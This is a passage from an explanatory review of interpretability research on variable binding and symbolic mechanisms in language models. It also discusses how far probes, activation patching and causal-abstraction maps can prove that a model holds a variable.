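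The systematic method seems to generalize across variables and digits. Another model learned equally well when the researchers left a tenth of the combinations of variables and digits out of its training. The original model also did well on chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was below line 2. This is limited evidence, because a chain of 13 in a program of 16 assignments leaves only three other lines, so the model has at most four digits to choose from. A 12-layer model also can't follow 13 steps at one layer per step, so it must either combine several steps, as in the associative algorithm, or use another shortcut.

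Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all variables from the end of each line. The best probe got only 31 percent of the values right, and the researchers suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the model processes every line before it reaches the question, so this processing can't depend on which chain the question asks about. If the model passes a digit along one chain at this stage, it must pass digits along the other chains too. It therefore probably computes many of the values as it reads and stores each one at its own line, so a probe on a single vector would miss most of them.

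### Heads that work with roles

A pretrained model has seen far more varied text than these programs, so it may have learned a method less tied to one task. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a method in Llama-3.1-70B. They tested it on two rules, ABA and ABB. After the ABA examples "cup tree cup" and "moon ball moon", the right way to continue "door lamp" is "door". After the ABB examples "cup tree tree" and "moon ball ball", it is "lamp". The experiments used random tokens, so the model couldn't rely on what the words mean, and it was still right 95 percent of the time.

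Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work one after another:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. They attend to the matching word but copy mainly its place in the example, which gives the third word a role, A or B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look back from the end of the text at the third word of each example and predict which role comes next.
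3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

The roles A and B are variables in this account, so the heads should treat them the same way whatever words fill them. Yang and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts in which the same word has different roles. In "cup tree cup", the last word repeats the first, while in "tree cup cup" it repeats the second. Copying the output of the first two groups of heads from one text into the other should change the role but not the word, and the model's answers shifted as predicted. When the researchers disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

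The roles are not fully abstract, since the output of the first two groups still contains some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

There is also fairly good evidence that the mechanisms carry over to other tasks and models. The same three groups appeared in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on the ABA task, letter-string analogies and word analogies. The results for the older GPT-2 models were less clear.

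Such a circuit can also be present in a model that performs badly. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the text. With no examples to indicate the rule, accuracy was 1 percent, but copying in activations from a run with more examples raised it to 56 percent. With one example, the same procedure raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent. The examples therefore seem to supply a rule to a circuit that training has already built.

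### What the training data must contain

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb asked what kind of training produces these heads. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on texts containing one complete example and one unfinished one. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, so they inferred the rule in much the same way as the large models.

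The small models applied the rule differently from large models and did not develop the other two groups of heads. At the end of the text, a small model keeps the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role. Over the next layers, it rotates these subspaces under one rule but not the other, so that the right word ends up in the subspace that determines the output. Probes trained on ABA texts and tested on ABB texts support this account, since they always identified the words' roles up to layer 4 and the answer from layer 7 on. Li and Webb's findings about the effects of training therefore apply to how models infer a rule, but may not apply to how large models use it.

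Their main test swaps a role. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA texts, did the same for ABB texts, and edited that word's vector *z* in every layer:

*z*′ = *z* − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB)

An ABA text should now produce the ABB answer. The *flip rate* is the percentage of texts for which it does.

| What varied in training | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
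|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| size of the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| tokens that only ever have one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The flip rate rises with diversity in every row. The models trained on 200 examples failed on new texts altogether, so we would expect them to lack a general mechanism. The last row is more informative because all of its models were almost always right on new texts of the usual kind. If every token appears only as A or only as B, a model can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two.

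Li and Webb then reversed the tokens' roles. Models trained on fully biased data with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while models with much larger vocabularies succeeded whatever the bias. A large vocabulary can make up for biased data, presumably because memorising a role for each of thousands of tokens is harder. Li and Webb also used reversed texts to measure the flip rates in the last row, so the low flip rate and the failure on reversed roles are not fully independent.

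Some models learned the general solution late. With a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer model first became accurate by using a statistical shortcut, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller two-layer model had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as it was accurate. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the shortcut. Whether a model looks symbolic can therefore depend on its size and when researchers examine it, as well as on the data.

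### Networks without attention

Li and Webb removed features that seem to make attention well suited to this task, one at a time. These features include comparing tokens and separating the key that finds an item from the value it returns. Models with separate weights for every position, or with identical queries, keys and values, still reached a flip rate of 100 percent. Models that compared tokens with a small network instead of the usual multiplication reached about 90 percent. A network with no attention, which receives the whole text as a single vector, reached 100 percent in all five runs but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

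Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matters more than architecture. The evidence from the network without attention is somewhat weaker, because that network has no separate vector for each token. In a transformer, the edit changes only the third word's vector, but in this network it changes the whole state, including whatever the later layers use to choose the answer. The result shows that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, though how it does so is still unknown.

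The same pattern partly holds for binding. In a second task, the model reads a text such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". Li and Webb replaced the tag of one pair with that of the other. The flip rate was 100 percent when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but 44 percent when each token could be only one or the other. Ordinary language resembles the second case, since "Ann" is nearly always a person and "pie" a food. Large language models still develop tags, so something else about ordinary text, perhaps its much greater variety, must cause this.

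### Algebra with tokens that have no fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, went further and made it impossible to learn anything about individual tokens. They trained a 4-layer transformer on facts from small groups, which are sets with an operation like adding hours on a clock. In each text, they assigned letters to the group's elements at random. For a three-hour clock, k might stand for 0, m for 1 and t for 2 in one text, and m might stand for 0 in the next.

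When number tokens keep their meaning, networks often learn to represent numbers geometrically, for instance as points on circles. Todd and colleagues found that their model instead learned rules about how the letters relate:

- If the text contains "mt = k", the model copies the answer to "mt =". It can also use this fact to answer "tm =".
- If the text contains "km = m", then k changes nothing, so "tk =" must give t.
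- If the text contains "mm = t" and "mk = m", then "mt =" can't give t or m, which leaves k.

Accuracy was between 97 and 100 percent on texts designed to test each of these strategies with 50 facts, but only 60 percent when the model had to chain several facts together. The model was nearly perfect on eight-element groups that it had not seen in training, but it did worse on structures that break some of the rules of groups and failed on those with almost no rules. Its strategies work for any assignment of letters, but they depend on regularities that all its training tasks shared.

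The attention head that does most of the copying promotes f as the answer to "kc =" if the text contains "ck = f", even in groups where the order matters and the answer is different. So a mechanism can work with any symbols and still apply a rule in cases where the rule doesn't hold.

Symbolic and geometric strategies can go together, although Todd and colleagues contrast them. The rotation in Li and Webb's models is a geometric operation, but it is also symbolic because it works on roles that any token can fill.

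### One subspace for paintings, beliefs and memories

Pretrained models allow a direct test of whether a mechanism carries over from one kind of text to another. Steele and colleagues measured how well their subspace for a cup's colour in one kind of context, such as a painting, works in others, such as beliefs and memories. They used a *transfer index*:

index = (other − random) / (own − random)

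Here "own" is the percentage of answers that change when they use the subspace trained on that kind of context, "other" is the percentage for a subspace trained on a different kind, and "random" is the percentage for a random subspace of the same size. If these are 100, 80 and 30 percent, the index is 50/70, or 0.71.

The average index was 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B, 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a single mechanism. Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just reached this threshold, and some of their individual runs fell below it. Subspaces from texts about paintings also transferred less well than the others. "Largely shared" would describe these results better than "one mechanism".

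Steele and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the same subspace to report a colour and to reason about it. In the texts, blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace changed the reported colour every time but never changed the person. Intervening on another changed the person every time and the reported colour in 32 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the model uses different subspaces to report colours and to reason about them.

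The choice of layer may explain part of this separation more simply. They edited Qwen2.5-3B at layer 34 of 36, which may be too late for the model to apply the sorting rule to a new colour. In Falcon3-3B, editing the subspace for the reported colour at layer 13 of 22 changed the person in 49 percent of cases. Editing several earlier layers in both models would show how much of the separation depends on the layer edited.

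### Task type and particular pairs

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, argues that models carry over the type of a task more reliably than the particular pairs in it. Kim gave models texts with examples that match names with foods or with sports. When Kim copied the output of a late feed-forward layer from a text about foods into one about sports, the model's predictions shifted towards foods in every trial. To test a particular pair, Kim copied the whole residual stream at the last token from a text that matches Tim with basketball into one that matches him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62 percent of cases.

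The 100 and 62 percent figures can't be compared fairly, because the first experiment counts any shift towards foods as a success while the second requires one exact word. Kim also made the second patch in layer 22 of a 24-layer model, where the vector may already contain the answer. In that case, the experiment tests how well an answer carries over to a new text and provides little evidence about whether the link between Tim and basketball does.

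Kim's explanation for the failures, that a strong expectation from training makes a new pair harder to impose, is also uncertain. In a comparison of 24 pairs, models succeeded more often with such an expectation (83 percent) than without one (42 percent).

The finding about task type is better supported. Across eight transformer models, patching from another text with the same type of task preserved the full effect of the examples on average, while patching from a different type preserved about 1 percent. Kim found a similar contrast in Mamba, which has no attention.

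### How training on images changes binding

Further training on quite different data can also change which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that models with additional training on images often do better on text-only tasks. On one retrieval task, Qwen3-8B answered 62.6 percent of questions correctly, while its vision version, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 76.0 percent correctly.

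To find out why, they trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes, match each shape with an item, and ask which item belongs to, for example, the red shape. The model was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but did badly on longer ones. They then replaced the descriptions with pictures, and later mixed pictures and text, still with at most eight shapes. Because a picture takes up many tokens, training on pictures also gives the model practice with later positions in the input. They therefore trained other versions with meaningless filler tokens between the shapes. They identified each model's main mechanism with the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

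| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| text only | 37.2% | position |
| text with filler | 57.5% | position, with some matching by content |
| images and text | 69.5% | content |
| images and text with filler | 83.6% | content |

Buzeta and colleagues argue that a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help the model find the matching item. In their account, the model has to match colours and shapes instead, and it keeps using this method when it returns to text. The results fit this explanation, but filler alone raised accuracy by 20 points while changing the mechanism only slightly, so part of the improvement must come from practice with more positions.

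In pretrained models, the shift is in the same direction but mostly small. The ratio of matching by content to matching by position rose from 1.38 in the text model to 1.50 in the vision version for Qwen2, from 1.22 to 1.28 for Qwen2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 for Qwen3. The vision versions may also differ from the text models in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on images.

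Some of the small networks that match by content attach the colour to the shape and use the colour to find the item, while others use the colour to find the shape and then match by shape. Which method a network learns seems to depend on the component that turns pictures into tokens, and even on its random initial weights. Buzeta and colleagues could predict from the training that a network would rely on content, but not which content it would use as the key.

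## What probes and interventions can prove

Buzeta and colleagues used patching to identify the main mechanism in each of their networks, and nearly every other claim about variables in language models also depends on a probe or a patch. Either method can succeed even when the model doesn't have the claimed variable. A probe can read information that the model ignores, and a patch can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. An explanation can also get a respectable average score when it is right for only some inputs.

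### Information that a model holds but does not use

Probe accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline always guesses the most common answer for each item. Measured against it, the gain of Agarwal's recipe probe shrinks to 6.4 points. Another baseline, used in the work on Othello, runs the same probe on an untrained network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a third, training the same probe on random labels. If the probe learns those too, it can memorise, so its success on the real labels proves little.

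A probe that beats all three baselines may still decode information that the model doesn't use. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) looked for the clearest case, where a model answers wrongly while a probe decodes the right answer from its activations. They randomly paired eight entities with eight tasks in each text, added 64 random tokens, and asked the model for one entity's task. They tested 16 open models, ranging from 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of the models made enough errors to study. When a model answered wrongly, the probe was right about 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess among the eight tasks in the text.

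To rule out that the probe had just picked out a prominent word, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the entity in the question. The probe then gave the new entity's task about half of the time, so its output does carry some information about the binding. But the probe was also wrong in about two thirds of the cases where the models made errors, so most errors don't seem to be of this kind.

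They then tried to correct the errors in eight models. They moved the vector at the last token away from the average vector for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's answer whenever the two answers differed. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Errors repaired with a random direction | Errors repaired when given the right answer |
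|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 75 | 67 | 8 | 94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49 | 76 | 63 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 47 | 29 | 6 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25 | 29 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89 | 90 | 52 | 18 | 100 |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 points on average, although the edit made 3 to 36 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. The improvement shows that the probe's reading is useful and that later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show that the model had a working binding and merely failed to use it. Moving a vector towards the average for a task may simply make the model output that task's name, in which case the answer comes from the probe.

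The method also has limits that matter for multi-step problems. When a later instruction changed a pairing, the probe did little better than the baseline on Pythia-1.4B's errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which researchers could detect errors from activations but not correct them by editing.

### Patches that take an unused route

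A patch that swaps only one direction of a vector can change the answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. Of its three hidden units, the first and third copy the input and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect.

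| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with unit 3 copied from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 copied from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch raises the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so their values become 3 and 2. The second unit, which is never active in an ordinary run, is now active and changes the output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the first two units carry the number.

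Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. In their texts, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model represents the order of the two names and found no significant role for the feed-forward part of the ninth layer, but Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that seemed to carry the order. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent, while patching the whole feed-forward part slightly increased the preference.

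Their test for such an illusion removes the part of the direction that cannot affect later components, then patches again. This reduced the effect from 47 to 14 percent, but only from 141 to 128 percent for a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. An effect above 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. They expect such illusions to be common in feed-forward layers because at least three quarters of the dimensions there have no effect on the output.

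Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects genuine explanations. When they applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, which does carry the number, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. But that figure depends on the length of the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Makelov and colleagues restore its length before they patch. With that correction, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the sum of the first two, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues also note that rotating the coordinates of the three units would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, the evidence against the feed-forward direction comes from patching the whole component.

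Wu and colleagues also point out that patching this direction changed only 4.2 percent of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find a variable rather than as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so a patch that removes half of the model's preference matters even if the answer stays the same. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both locate the order of the names in the residual stream after the ninth layer. Wu and colleagues' best point is that, in a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any others.

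Most binding experiments are less vulnerable to this illusion because they patch whole vectors or directions in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider it less likely.

### Why the map has to be simple

To test whether an algorithm describes a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map.

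The task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, shows why the choice matters. Imagine a network that gives each type of input a number, keeps the number in one unit beside an unused unit, and looks up the answer in a table:

| Number | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | True |
| 1 | no | yes | False |
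| 2 | yes | no | False |
| 3 | yes | yes | True |

To test whether the network has a variable "first pair matches", we copy the variable's value from an input of type 2 into one of type 1. Both pairs should now match, so the answer should become True. An unrestricted map can translate the unit's 1 into "no, yes", change this to "yes, yes" and translate it back into a 3, and the network then answers True. All such swaps succeed because the map handles the first pair separately, although the network never does. If the map must be a rotation, the swap leaves a number between 1 and 2 in the unit, never 3, so the network correctly fails the test.

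Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can align a network perfectly with any algorithm for a task the network solves. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that every layer keeps all inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order for the algorithm's variables.

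In practice, even networks that can't do the task can pass this test. Sutter and colleagues found that, on texts like the one about Mary and John, maps made of small neural networks reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their score followed the model's own accuracy much more closely than the neural-network maps' score did.

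The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names outside the training set, the maps failed, so this kind of test can expose a false success. Allowing only linear maps is another safeguard, but it can miss a real variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complex a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case. At a minimum, a map should fit the trained network better than it fits a network with random weights. Otherwise, it isn't evidence of what training has produced.

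### Explanations that hold for some inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy of 78 percent could mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to distinguish these cases:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. For every pair of inputs, patch in both directions, and link the two if the model gives the predicted answer both times.
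3. Search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

They first tried it on a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false. At one token, a direction seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 78 percent. The sorting produced a group of inputs in which "A and B" was nearly always false. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so in this group a direction that holds only C looks like one that holds the answer. The 78 percent accuracy came from a good representation of C rather than a noisy representation of the answer.

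Li and colleagues then tested the positional account of entity binding, according to which the model finds an item by its clause's position in the list. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten clauses, and it answered more than 98 percent of the questions correctly. Only 24 percent of the input pairs were interchangeable. The sorting separated questions about the first three clauses and the last from questions about the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same pattern by checking each position in turn.

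When Li and colleagues selected new inputs by this rule alone, 81 percent of the pairs were interchangeable. A classifier that used the model's internal features instead raised this to 97 percent. The rule is still more informative, because it describes where the explanation applies in terms that someone could have predicted. Choosing inputs for which an explanation works and then reporting that it works for them risks circularity. Testing on new inputs reduces the risk, but the explanation is still incomplete if no one knows why the classifier picks out the right inputs.

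### Tests of coherence

Another way to test for a represented state is to ignore the activations and check whether a model's behaviour is consistent with having one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two measures, which they applied to puzzles about three people in three seats:

- **Compression precision** uses two sets of statements that leave the same seating arrangements possible. For example, "Ann is in seat 1, Pete is in seat 2" and "Pete is in seat 2, Tim is in seat 3" both describe the same arrangement. The model should accept the same further statements after each. The score is the share of such pairs for which it does.
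- **Distinction recall** uses two sets that leave different arrangements possible. "Pete is in seat 2" can follow "Ann is in seat 1" but not "Ann is in seat 2". The score is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first set and rejects after the second.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. The result is now of historical interest, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable. The compression measure is also strict, because a single inconsistent continuation makes a pair fail. But the gap shows that a perfect score on a task doesn't establish that a model represents the situation consistently.

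A successful probe does not prove that a model has a coherent map of its task. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. In a model trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection 91 percent of the time, and almost every turn the model predicted was legal. But the model scored only 0.10 on compression precision, which measures how often it treats two partial routes as equivalent when they reach the same intersection and have the same destination. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. A model trained on random routes scored 0.50 on compression precision, and 97 percent of its routes were still valid when half of its turns were replaced.

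Their later test asks whether a model draws on the state when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 labelled examples. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same label to other sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give the same label to different boards. They scored these two properties from 0, for no information, to 1:

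| Transformer | Same label for same board | Different labels for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The model trained on Othello tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, and the training had not made it more likely to rely on the board itself. This is compatible with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, because a model can use the board to choose a move without using it to learn an unrelated label. The sample was also narrow, as all the games were ten-move openings that end in the same position.

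Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure partly to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens stand for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could see. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity, measured by R² (1 is perfect).

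| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. It predicted better than the version with two positions. A model can therefore fail a test for one set of variables because it has learned another set that suits its task. But Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, so it shows what their models encode but not whether the models would use that information on a new task.

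### What a convincing case needs

These objections suggest what evidence researchers need before they can say that a model has a variable:

- A probe reads the variable better than guessing allows, and better than the same probe does in an untrained network.
- Swapping the variable produces the particular answer that the algorithm predicts, ideally one that is wrong for both original texts, while random changes of the same size do not.
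- The map from activations to variables is simple, works on names and objects that researchers did not use to fit it, and does not fit an untrained network equally well.
- The explanation states which inputs it covers, and it holds for new inputs of that kind.

A claim that a model represents a whole situation needs more, because the model should also treat different descriptions of the same situation alike.

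Feng and Steinhardt's experiment swapping binding tags nearly meets this standard, but only for texts with two or three pairs. Emami and colleagues' probes on the Blocksworld planners meet at most the first condition.
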